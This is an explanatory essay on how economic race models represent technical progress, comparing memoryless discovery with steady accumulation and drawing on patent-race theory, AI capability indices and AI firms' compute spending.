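# Steady scaling or random breakthroughs: how to model technical progress in an AI race

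## What a race model has to say about technical progress

A race model is a mathematical model of rivals who spend effort to reach a technical goal first or to stay at the technical frontier. Economists built the early ones around 1980 to study firms competing for patents, and several are now applying the same tools to companies that develop AI. Every race model needs a rule for how effort turns into progress, and much of what the model predicts, including how much a head start helps, follows from that rule.

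Take two AI firms with equal staff, money and computers. Firm A is three months ahead of firm B. What happens to the lead?

Suppose A and B are looking for the same discovery, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding it in any month, however long it has been looking. If A starts three months early, it has about a 14 per cent chance of winning before B starts. If A hasn't found the discovery by then, its head start gives it no further advantage, and the two are equally likely to win.

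Suppose instead that progress is steady, so that each month of work moves a firm the same distance. If B cannot work faster than A, B reaches every point three months after A, as long as both keep going.

Or suppose that progress is mostly steady but that now and then a firm finds a better method, worth several months of ordinary work. If A is three months ahead, a jump worth two months leaves B a month behind, while one worth four puts B a month ahead. A's lead lasts until B makes a jump larger than the gap, or a few smaller ones that add up to it while A makes none.

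The three cases have the same firms and differ only in the progress rule, the part of the model that links effort to results.

### The parts of a race model

The other parts are the players, their effort, the prize, and what rivals can see of each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, have all of them in a small space. Their players are two profit-seeking AI firms. Effort is a speed that each firm picks at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing flat out). There is no finishing line: each firm earns a stream of profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Meanwhile safety research advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the more capable firm is ahead of it, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The progress rule is one line:

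$$A_i(t) = A_i(0) + \int_0^t a_i(s)\,ds$$

Firm $i$'s capability $A_i$ is its starting capability plus the sum of all the speeds $a_i$ it has chosen since. Luck plays no part in this progress, since the only random element in the model is the disaster.

Patent models usually do have a finishing line. In the race that Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, analysed, the first firm to make a discovery wins a patent, and the loser gets nothing or the smaller profits of an imitator. Here the progress rule is all about chance:

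$$h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi}$$

The hazard rate $h$ is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 5 per cent a month, the chance of a discovery within a year is about 46 per cent rather than 60, because each month's 5 per cent applies only if there has been no discovery so far. Present effort is $u$, and $z$ is the stock of knowledge from past effort. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much effort and knowledge each matter, and $\psi$ sets whether extra knowledge helps more or less as the stock grows.

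When $\gamma$ is zero, knowledge drops out and the process is memoryless, so past effort does not change the present chance of success. If that chance is 5 per cent a month, a firm that has searched for two years can expect to wait another 20 months, the same as a firm that opened yesterday. The early patent-race models worked this way. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that such a contest is hardly a race, since "no firm can ever pull ahead".

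In models of AI development, hazard rates can describe disasters as well as discoveries. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds. In the paper's illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the critical period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they put into research would lengthen it to 69 months.

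A firm can respond only to progress it knows about, so the race depends partly on what rivals can see. In the model by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, each firm observes the other with a delay, which gives a follower time to catch up before the leader can react. As the delay shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches epsilon-preemption, in which an arbitrarily small lead makes the rival drop out at once. Fudenberg and Koh also study delayed observation, with AI firms whose internal models stay hidden until deployment. A longer delay makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before anyone notices.

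How hard the firms work is determined by the model's equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own, rather than chosen by the modeller. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and going flat out costs 1. Firms at equal speeds each win half the time, and a firm that goes flat out against a slow rival wins 80% of the time. If both go slowly, each expects 5, but either could expect 7 by speeding up, so this is not an equilibrium. If both go flat out, each expects 4, and a firm that slowed down would expect only 2. Both therefore go flat out, though both would be better off if both went slowly.

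Most race models that unfold over time use a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on the current state of the race and no player can gain by deviating, whatever that state is. For example, a player might race when behind and pause when two months ahead. This excludes strategies that depend on the race's history, such as pausing until the rival breaks its word and then racing forever. A race can have more than one such equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the disaster hazard is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high.

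The progress rule determines what the model's "state" must include. A memoryless rule requires no record of past effort, but under steady accumulation the state must include the gap between the firms, and they can base their decisions on it.

### Effort and results in AI

Much of an AI firm's effort can be measured in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

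A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. In an older example from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to about 75 per cent. The formula predicted that a $1 billion model would reach only about 80 per cent. The returns diminish sharply, but a firm can predict them before it spends the money.

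CSET added that the record pass rates of the time were already above those figures, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models. That is close to what the field calls algorithmic progress, which means improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. Estimating its size requires a common measure of capability, usually the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. GPT-4 scores 126. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 with little more than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. The comparison is imperfect because Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, which also spends compute working through a problem before it answers, but training compute alone would have put it below GPT-4.

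Some algorithmic progress comes in small improvements that nobody outside the firm would notice. A breakthrough is a single algorithmic advance whose timing is uncertain and whose effect is large compared with the usual gap between rivals. The four-month jump that put firm B ahead is an example.

### Points and months

A lead can be measured in capability or in the months a rival needs to match it, and converting one to the other requires a rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, firm A's three-month lead equals 3.5 points. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 3.5 points would have been a seven-month lead.

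Converting a gap in points into a lag in months is messier with real data. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. But at 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months. Part of the difference arises because the frontier moves only when a better model is released, while a fitted line rises continuously. The first model to pass a given score therefore tends to do so later than the line predicts, which makes the follower's lag look shorter.

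The gap between two developers can also be measured backward or forward in time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) defines the backward-looking gap as how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap as how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the American models with the closest scores on either side of it were 4.4 and 5.3 months old, and fitted trend lines gave a backward-looking gap of 6.1 months. The forward-looking gap was 11 months, measured from the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model of that spring, to when the Chinese trend line would reach its estimated score. If both firms moved at the same steady pace, the two gaps would be equal. They differ here because the backward-looking gap depends on the leader's past pace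 and the forward-looking gap depends on the follower's future pace, which is a guess about the progress rule.

Modellers can avoid some of this by defining the unit inside the model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long limits on AI development could hold, measures the follower's lag in months of full-speed progress, so the lag does not change just because both sides slow down.

None of these units helps if the rivals are ahead at different things. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering benchmarks Fable led 167 to 164. If the prize is automating software work, Anthropic was ahead, and a race model built on the overall index would have put the wrong company in the lead.

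### Three kinds of predictability

People who say AI progress is predictable may mean the average pace, the date when a particular firm reaches a given milestone, or the order in which firms finish. They switch between these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The average pace of progress has looked regular for as long as the method of making progress stayed the same. The 13 models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026 lie near a straight line. So do the ten that set records among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but their line is much flatter. Extending that flatter line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

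A straight trend line is consistent with random discovery. If the frontier moves by many small, independent, memoryless discoveries, the luck averages out, so where one expects 100 discoveries, the typical deviation is only about 10. The timing of individual records is better evidence against memorylessness. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tracked record-setting in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks, and found that records cluster. The more attempts had gone by since the last record, the more attempts the next one tended to take. The typical deviation also grew roughly in proportion to the number of records, whereas with independent discoveries it would grow with the square root of that number. Progress on a single task is therefore fairly predictable in the near future but not in the distant future. The ECI pools many benchmarks, which is probably one reason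 it looks much smoother.

Arrival dates are harder to predict than the average pace. Epoch AI draws a band around its trend line that should contain the next record-setting model nine times in ten. The line reaches a score of 165 in late August 2026, while the top of the band reaches it at the end of April and the bottom at about the end of November. That leaves about seven months of uncertainty over when the leading firm, whichever it is, will reach that score. A single firm can also drift away from the line. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro set the record in November 2025, less than a month after the line had reached the model's score. By August 2026 the industry had kept pace with the line, but the best score among Google's released models was 157, which the line had passed six months earlier.

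The order of finish depends on something else again. Let $g$ be the number of months by which A expects to beat B, let each firm's arrival date have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ months, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two dates. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

$$P(\text{A first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a three-month lead, a standard deviation of two months and unrelated errors, A wins 86 per cent of the time. Raise the standard deviation to six months and A's chance falls to 64 per cent. But now let the correlation be 0.9, because most of what could delay A (a chip shortage, say) would delay B too. A is back at 87 per cent, although nobody can date either arrival any better than before. What threatens a lead is the luck that the rivals do not share.

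Both patterns appear in the record. Every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, while the lag of Chinese models has varied between four and 14 months. The top place looks far less secure among individual models. The Decoder, a news site, reports 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. However, a firm that replaces its own best model adds to that count. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records in the reasoning era.

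### The modeller's task

The modeler first specifies what effort produces, whether past effort still counts, and where chance comes in. The next step is measurement, which for AI means estimating how much capability a given increase in training compute brings, how often breakthroughs arrive, and how many months of progress each is worth.

The modeller then has to test the rule, preferably against evidence that wasn't used to fit it. The average pace of progress is a weak test, because steady accumulation and many small random discoveries can both produce a straight line. A better test is which firm leads and for how long. If firms make equal efforts, a steady rule implies that the same firm stays in front, while a memoryless rule implies that the last winner is no more likely than its rival to win next time.

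It is safe to use the rule only after that, to solve for the equilibrium and find how hard the firms race and how long a lead lasts. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden models, for example, depends on the rule. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in their model because months of unseen work add up to a lead. If discovery were memoryless, those months would give the firm that cheated some extra chances to win, but if those failed, it would be level with its rival when the secrecy ended.

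## Treating discovery as a random event

Economists first modelled the patent race as a contest of pure chance. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) describes several identical firms that each spend money on research and get a random completion date in return. The firm with the earliest date takes the whole prize.

### From effort to a winner

Firm $i$'s spending $x_i$ buys a hazard rate $h_i$, which stays the same until someone makes the discovery. The first dollars may bring increasing returns, since a laboratory needs some minimum of equipment to do anything useful, but beyond some point each extra dollar adds less. The chance that the firm has succeeded by time $t$ is

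$$1 - e^{-h_i t}$$

This is the exponential distribution, the only continuous one without memory, and the average wait is $1/h_i$.

Firm $i$ also has rivals, whose luck is independent of its own. The chance that firm $j$ is still searching at time $t$ is $e^{-h_j t}$. The chance that all the firms are still searching is the product of these terms, $e^{-Ht}$, where $H$ is the sum of all the hazard rates. The time to the first discovery is therefore also exponentially distributed, with an average of $1/H$.

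For firm $i$ to win at time $t$, nobody can have succeeded earlier, and firm $i$ must succeed at that moment. Adding up over all possible moments gives

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_0^\infty h_i\, e^{-Ht}\, dt = \frac{h_i}{H}$$

If three labs each have a hazard rate of 2 per cent a month, their combined rate is 6 per cent, so the average wait for a discovery is 16.7 months and each lab wins a third of the time. If one lab doubles its hazard rate, the combined rate rises to 8 per cent and the average wait falls to 12.5 months. That lab now wins 50 per cent of the time, and the other two fall to 25 per cent each even though their own hazard rates haven't changed. There is a 38 per cent chance that a year passes without a discovery. If that happens, the labs can still expect to wait another 12.5 months, and their chances of winning are still 50, 25 and 25 per cent.

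A deadline lowers each lab's chance of winning but leaves the labs' shares unchanged. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) considers races in which a discovery earns nothing after a fixed date. If the three labs' funding ran out after a year, the fastest lab would have a 31 per cent chance of winning and the others about 15 per cent each. If firms are patient and have no deadline, only the shares matter. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) points out that the race is then the same game as a Tullock contest, a standard model of lobbying in which a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

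Adding up hazard rates assumes that six labs make discoveries at twice the rate of three equally good ones. Müller and Upmann (2026) drop that assumption in *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races*. If one firm's research largely substitutes for another's, a second entrant has little to gain, so each firm tries to enter first. If their research is complementary enough, the advantage of moving early disappears and they invest at the same time.

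### Paying once or paying by the month

How much effort a firm chooses depends on when it pays. Let $V$ be the value of the prize on the day of the discovery, and $r$ the rate at which the firm discounts future money. Loury's firm pays $x_i$ once, at the start, so its expected profit is

$$\pi_i = \frac{V h_i}{r + H} - x_i$$

Discounting the prize at rate $r$ has the same effect here as adding a rival with a hazard rate of $r$, because delay reduces the prize's present value much as the risk of losing it to a rival reduces its expected value.

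Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the cost. Their firm pays a fixed sum $F$ to enter, and then $x_i$ per unit of time until somebody succeeds:

$$\pi_i = \frac{V h_i - x_i}{r + H} - F$$

This looks like a small change, but it reverses the effect of adding rivals.

In Loury's version, a new rival lowers each firm's chance of winning without changing the cost of its research, so each firm invests less. More exactly, if the rivals' combined hazard rate is $a$, an extra unit of hazard is worth $V(r+a)/(r+a+h_i)^2$ to firm $i$. This value falls as $a$ rises if firm $i$'s own hazard rate is below $r+a$, which is always true when two or more equal firms compete. A firm with a higher hazard rate than all its rivals combined can be an exception and might respond to a new rival by investing more.

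In Lee and Wilde's version a new rival lowers the expected bill as well as the expected prize, because the payments are likely to stop sooner. To see why effort goes up, it helps to use a form of the result from Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, his Oxford doctoral thesis. Write $c(h)$ for the running cost of a hazard rate $h$, and $W$ for what it is worth to the firm, leaving aside the entry fee, to be in the race with no winner yet. The firm raises its effort until

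$$c'(h) = V - W$$

A firm that makes the discovery wins the prize but gives up the value of still being in the race, so its gain from winning now is the prize minus that value. More rivals lower that value, which raises the gain from winning now and makes each firm work harder.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. The prize is worth 100, money loses 1 per cent of its value a month, and a lab's costs rise with the square of its hazard rate. The costs are set so that three labs would each choose a hazard rate of 2 per cent under either payment rule. The number of labs then doubles to six.

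| | Pay once, 3 labs | Pay once, 6 labs | Pay monthly, 3 labs | Pay monthly, 6 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per lab (% a month) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Average wait (months) | 16.7 | 10.5 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Average total spending per lab | 10.2 | 6.4 | 13.9 | 7.6 |

Discovery comes sooner with six labs in both cases. The last row shows why the phrase "each firm invests more" can mislead. When labs pay monthly, each one's spending rises from 0.83 to 1.01 a month, but its average total falls by almost half because the race ends much sooner. Vickers pointed out that one model's result is about a lump sum and the other's is about a rate, in response to a textbook that had called the two results opposite.

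### Chips, staff and rented compute

An AI firm has both upfront and ongoing costs. If it buys chips in advance and a rival makes the discovery first, it can't undo the purchase, as in Loury's model. It pays its staff by the month and can redeploy them or let them go, as in Lee and Wilde's model. Compute rented by the month is also an ongoing cost.

A cost is a Loury cost if the firm cannot stop paying it, regardless of when the bills arrive. A non-cancellable three-year cloud contract is a Loury cost even if the firm pays monthly. Chips are only partly a Loury cost if the firm could resell them or use them to serve customers. A modeller would have to look at an AI firm's contracts to know how much of its budget is committed in this way.

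Vickers worked out a mixed model in which firms pay for laboratories and equipment at the start and pay researchers until someone succeeds. Under some simplifying assumptions, a new competitor makes both kinds of spending rise or both fall, because better-equipped researchers are more productive, but he could not establish which. The model therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a new competitor would make AI firms buy fewer chips and hire more researchers.

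Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, thought the monthly version was more realistic because firms can and would stop work once a rival had the patent. That argument is weaker for AI, where usually no patent blocks a lab that comes second, and the lab keeps spending to catch up.

### Free entry, imitation and changes of pace

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, used a model like Loury's to ask how many laboratories the market would support and how fast they would work. They found that competition in research speeds up innovation, and that firms may research faster than is best for society while taking too few risks.

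Loury had similarly concluded that, for a given number of firms, each spends more than would be best for all of them together. When a firm raises its hazard rate, part of its gain is a chance of winning that it takes from its rivals, and it has no reason to consider their loss. Too many firms also enter, at least where research has increasing returns at first. Neither result depends on Loury's assumption about when firms pay. The harm in his model is duplicated work, whereas in Gan's model of AI labs it is a shared risk of catastrophe.

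In all these models each firm picks its effort once and sticks to it. Reinganum, first in *Dynamic games of innovation* (1981) and then in the 1982 paper, let firms adjust their effort during the race based on the date and on how much knowledge everyone had built up. In equilibrium the firms ignored the knowledge and responded only to the date, working harder as a fixed final day approached. As in Lee and Wilde's model, each firm worked harder when it had more rivals.

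Vickers showed that effort rose in Reinganum's model partly because it discounted the firms' costs but not the prize, so the prize grew steadily more attractive relative to the cost of pursuing it. When he discounted both and moved the final day into the distant future, effort became constant, at the same level as in Lee and Wilde's simpler model. This fits a memoryless process, in which firms have no reason to change pace as time passes.

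Reinganum also allowed the losers to earn something by imitating the winner. The more profitable imitation is, the less effort each firm makes, and an extra rival can then slow research down. In AI, a follower can often reproduce a published method, so a model that gives the winner everything will tend to overstate how hard the labs race.

### A contest without a leader

Fudenberg and colleagues' complaint, that no firm can pull ahead, goes deeper than it may seem. One might reply that the firms surely learn something as they work. Vickers's version of the model includes that learning. Each firm builds up knowledge at a steady rate, and the discovery needs some unknown amount of it. The chance that $z$ units are too few is $e^{-z}$. Suppose a firm already has $u$ units and hasn't succeeded. The chance that $z$ more will still be too few is

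$$\frac{e^{-(u+z)}}{e^{-u}} = e^{-z}$$

which doesn't depend on $u$. The firm has learned a great deal, but it has also found out that what it learned was not enough, and with this distribution the two cancel exactly.

This is why nobody in the model has a reason to give up. Fudenberg and colleagues note that firms in such models compete vigorously until the discovery, and no firm can use an early start to drive the others out. Vickers agreed that these are not properly models of races.

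He added that independent luck is part of the problem. Suppose the amount of knowledge needed is unknown but the same for every lab, because they are all working towards the same method. The date of the discovery is as unpredictable as before, and the leading lab's chance of success next month is still memoryless. But the lab with the most knowledge will reach the threshold first unless another lab overtakes it. A lead can therefore decide the race even when the discovery date is memoryless, if the labs share the same uncertainty. In Vickers's analysis, making the firms' luck more alike reduced the number that stayed active, and under some conditions it made the remaining ones work harder.

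Levin and Reiss (1984), in *Tests of a Schumpeterian Model of R&D and Market Structure*, called most theoretical models of the time stark, because they reduced a market to a number of identical firms and were not truly dynamic. Most also left out spillovers, in which one firm benefits from another's research. The assumption of identical firms and the omission of spillovers both matter for AI, because labs differ a lot in size and learn from one another's papers and former staff.

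### When the model is useful

The main argument for the memoryless rule is that it simplifies the mathematics. Modelers don't have to track what each firm knows, and the chances of winning and the average wait are simple fractions. Despite his criticism, Vickers used Loury's and Lee and Wilde's models as parts of larger ones. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) similarly treats Lee and Wilde's contest as a single round in a longer tug-of-war. A firm can be ahead in the tug-of-war because its position carries over from one round to the next, even though its effort within a round does not.

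Reinganum offered another defence, that if nobody has any idea how much knowledge a discovery will take, it may be reasonable to treat every new piece of work as equally likely to succeed. This assumption suits a one-off discovery for which researchers try many unrelated ideas and learn little from a failure about the next attempt. A search for a single training trick might be like that.

But the conditions are fairly strict. If researchers have a list of 100 candidates and know that exactly one works, each failure improves the odds, and after 50 failures the chance on the next try has doubled from 1 to 2 per cent. If they aren't sure that the discovery is possible at all, each failure is evidence that it isn't. If the three labs, at 2 per cent a month each, begin by thinking the discovery is as likely to be possible as impossible, then after a year with no success they should put the chance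 that it is possible at only about one in three. Reinganum suggested that the final day in her model could be the date on which firms become convinced that the innovation is infeasible. But if firms know the hazard rate from the start, years of failure give them no reason to become convinced of this.

For AI, the most common misuse of the rule would be to apply it where accumulated assets matter. In Lee and Wilde's model, a lab with five years of data, code and experience would pay nothing for a rival's research records, and would lose nothing if a thief copied its own. Chips can matter in Loury's model, where a firm's initial purchase sets its hazard rate for the whole race, but the firm cannot build an advantage by adding more later. If an analysis of real AI firms implies that their accumulated assets are worthless, the progress rule is probably the reason.

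The model also cannot show how a lead affects effort. Its assumptions imply that a lab three months behind always works as hard as it would if it were level. Giving the leader a higher hazard rate, say 3 per cent against the follower's 2, does not solve this, because it makes the leader permanently faster rather than ahead. The leader then wins 60 per cent of the time. If neither lab has succeeded after two years, the leader's chance is still 60 per cent, even if the follower has spent those years building up more data and know-how. The knowledge stock in Doraszelski's model is one way to avoid this problem.

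## Treating progress as steady accumulation

Under the opposite rule, all past effort counts. Each firm builds up a stock of progress, and the first to reach a publicly known level wins. Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms uses the same progress rule but has no finish line. A firm that starts behind would have to work faster to catch up, but in most versions of the model it gives up instead, often before making any effort.

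### Working back from the finish

*Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a textbook chapter by Osborne (2004), describes a small race between two firms, A and B, that take turns. On its turn, a firm can stay where it is for nothing, take one step for 1, or take two steps for 4. The first to finish wins a prize worth, say, 6.5, and neither firm gets its spending back. Such a race can be solved by backward induction, which means working out what happens near the finish and then using that answer to work out what happens further away.

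If both firms are within two steps of the finish, whichever moves first finishes at once. If A is two steps away and B is three, B can't finish on its next turn, and A can finish on the turn after that whatever B does. B therefore spends nothing, and A can take its two steps one at a time, at a total cost of 2 rather than 4.

So a firm wins if it gets within two steps of the finish while its rival is still three or more away. A firm three or four steps away can get there in one turn. If both firms are three or four steps away, the first to move wins. If one is and the other is farther away, the closer firm wins and the other never starts. The same reasoning applies at five and six steps. Beyond six, even a firm with no rival would spend more to finish than the prize is worth.

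Osborne's race simplifies the one in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), which has continuous distances and more general costs. Harris and Vickers found the same pattern of zones. In some zones one firm wins regardless of who moves first, and in others that order decides the winner. As the time between turns shrinks, the zones where the first move matters usually shrink too, because no firm would spend more than the prize in one turn and money spent very quickly buys little progress. In the limit, almost any lead settles the race before it starts, a result called epsilon-preemption. The winner then behaves as if it had no rival. Where rivalry does change the winner's behaviour, it does so only in the first stage of the race.

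B doesn't try to catch up because A would speed up in response, but A needs enough money to do so. Suppose both firms start three steps away and A moves first. A expects to spend 3. But if B answered A's first step by taking one too, A would have to take two steps at once, raising its total spending to 5. If A's lenders refused to go beyond 3, B could respond to A's first step and win, so A wouldn't start. A borrowing limit can therefore decide the race even when the firm expects to stay within it.

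Being ahead in these models is also more than a matter of distance. Vickers worked through an example in which a firm's pace is its spending raised to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If the two firms discount the future equally and the race is worth running, A wins when

$$\frac{\text{B's distance}}{\text{A's distance}} > \left(\frac{V_B}{V_A}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are what the prize is worth to each. Take $\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so that doubling the pace costs four times as much. A firm that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can then start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival quit. Vickers thought this would often favour established firms. A company that already has a sales network, for instance, gains more from a new product than an entrant that would have to build one.

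### A head start when discovery is random

The argument so far assumes that the finish line is in a known place. But Fudenberg and colleagues showed that a tiny lead can be just as decisive when discovery depends on chance, if experience improves the odds.

In their one-stage model, a firm's experience is the time it has spent on research, and its hazard rate $h$ rises with experience. Each firm pays $c$ per unit of time while it stays in, and the first to make the discovery wins $V$. Firms can't change their pace, and a firm that stops is out for good. The result needs two conditions on profits. A firm with no rival must expect to make money:

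$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds}\,\bigl[h(t)V-c\bigr]\,dt > 0$$

And two firms that start together and both stay until the discovery must expect to lose it:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt-2\int_0^t h(s)\,ds}\,\bigl[h(t)V-c\bigr]\,dt < 0$$

The bracket is the expected gain at time $t$ minus the cost. The exponential is again the discounted chance that the race is still going, and the 2 appears because either firm could end it. The paper's first proposition is that if both conditions hold and one firm enters even slightly before the other, the only equilibrium is for the first firm to do the research and the second to drop out at once.

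Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100, research costs 3 a month, there is no discounting, and each month of experience adds 0.2 percentage points to a firm's monthly hazard rate. A lone firm expects to search for 28 months and spend 84, for an expected profit of 16. Two equal firms expect the race to last about 20 months, so each would spend 59 on average for an even chance of winning 100, an expected loss of about 9.

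If B starts a month after A and neither ever quits, B wins 48 per cent of the time, but both expect to lose money, so one of them ought to leave. Each one's prospects improve as it gains experience. About 2.4 months after B starts, A could expect to break even from then on, even against a rival that never quit, while B wouldn't reach that point until about 3.8 months. B has to leave because A never will once it passes its break-even point.

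A can foresee this. Just before its break-even point, A has no reason to leave, because B is about to quit and A will then have no rival. So B faces a rival that won't leave even at this earlier date, and B should quit earlier still. The same argument applies at each earlier date, back to the day B arrives.

Discovery is still random in this model. B quits despite a 48 per cent chance of winning, and A might search for years after B leaves. A's lead is safe because B can never become the favourite. As long as A keeps working, it stays a month ahead of B in experience, so its hazard rate is always higher.

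The profit conditions matter as much as the lead. With these costs and a one-month head start for A, B quits only if the prize is between about 84 and 121. Below 84, even a lone firm wouldn't pursue it, and above 121, B stays because staying is profitable. The ban on bluffing also matters, because if B could commit to continuing whatever happened, A might leave instead, despite its head start.

### When rivals see each other late

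For their other route to preemption, Fudenberg and colleagues return to a fixed finishing line and let firms choose their pace. In each round, a firm can stop, take one step at the slow pace or two at the fast pace, and it sees its rival's move only after the round ends. If both firms cross the line in the same round, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

Suppose the prize is 20, the fast pace costs 3 and the slow pace costs 1. When the leading firm has one step left, or both firms do if they are level, the positions have the following values.

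| Position | Expected value | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more steps ahead | 19 | Goes slowly |
| One step ahead | 17 | Goes fast 70% of the time, slowly 30% |
| Level | 7 | Goes fast |
| One step behind | 0 | Quits 80% of the time, goes fast 20% |
| Two or more steps behind | 0 | Quits |

If the two firms are tied and both go slowly, each has an even chance of winning 20 at a cost of 1, for an expected payoff of 9. But if one goes fast while the other stays slow, it wins outright and makes 17. Both therefore go fast, and each has an expected payoff of 7.

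A firm one step ahead has to vary its speed unpredictably, because its rival would go fast and catch up if the leader always went slowly, and would quit if the leader always went fast, making the extra speed a waste. The leader goes slowly just often enough that the rival gains nothing on average by chasing, since it pays 3 for a 30 per cent chance of a tie worth 10. The rival chases just often enough to make the leader indifferent between the two speeds. Going fast gives the leader 17 for certain. Going slowly gives it 19 if the rival quits and 9 if it doesn't, which also averages 17 because the rival quits 80 per cent of the time. The rival wins only 3 per cent of the time.

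A firm two steps behind can't catch up in one round. At best, it goes fast while the leader goes slowly and ends the round one step behind, a position worth nothing. Getting there would cost 3, so the firm quits and the leader finishes at its own pace. The firm would still quit if the prize were raised to 40. In the one-stage model, a larger prize could keep the follower in the race because it had a real chance of winning.

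Firms race hardest when they are level, because a step matters most then. Getting one step ahead raises the value of a firm's position from 7 to 17, and falling one behind cuts it to 0, while the fast pace costs only 2 more per round than the slow one. Two firms that are level with six steps to go will both go fast for three rounds and spend 18 between them on a prize of 20, whereas a lone firm would take six rounds and spend 6.

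The length of a round is the delay before a firm sees its rival's progress. Suppose the delay is three months, and a step is the progress a firm makes in that time at the slow pace. A follower up to three months behind might then try to catch up. If the delay halves, and the distance and cost of each move halve with it, only a follower up to six weeks behind might try. Better monitoring therefore makes the race less competitive, and as the delay approaches zero, the model returns to epsilon-preemption. Fudenberg and colleagues didn't insist on the result that being behind is worth exactly zero, which they expected to fail if discovery were uncertain enough and the delay long enough.

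### Would an AI firm that is behind lose money by staying in?

The follower quits only if staying in the race would cost more than it expects to win. This condition is easy to meet in patent models, because the loser gets nothing. An AI firm with the second-best model can still sell it, so the condition depends on whether those sales can pay for the research as well as for running the model.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. By his account, less than a third of this went on serving customers and most of the rest on research and development. Revenue from Claude covered the cost of serving it, so most of the compute bill was the cost of staying in the race. A lab would meet the condition for quitting if its sales could cover the cost of serving customers but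 never the cost of research as well. If the runner-up's sales can cover both, preemption fails completely, because no lead is large enough to drive it out while it can make a profit.

The filing also lists about $800 billion in chip contracts. If a firm can't cancel its orders or resell the chips, quitting saves it little, and it may carry on even if it regrets starting. Such a contract is close to the binding promise that Fudenberg and colleagues ruled out.

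### Could a richer follower go faster?

In the one-stage model B can't speed up, but real firms can. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year. If a firm starts out spending half as much as its rival and grows at Anthropic's rate while the rival grows at OpenAI's, its spending catches up in a little under two and a half years, although its accumulated total takes longer.

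Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* takes Anthropic's expansion as evidence that money is unlikely to be the first constraint on frontier compute. Chip supply looks like more of a constraint, since demand still exceeded it in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview*. A rich follower can outbid others for chips but can't order as many as it wants. The leader faces the same limit if it needs to respond quickly, which makes its threat to speed up less convincing than in Osborne's race.

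Still, a faster follower doesn't necessarily bring back competition. The lead is safe if the leader can see the follower speeding up and can match it. If the leader can't match it, Harris and Vickers's analysis implies that the follower may really be ahead, and the firm in front should quit. One firm still preempts the other, but a modeller who looked only at capability scores would expect the wrong firm to leave.

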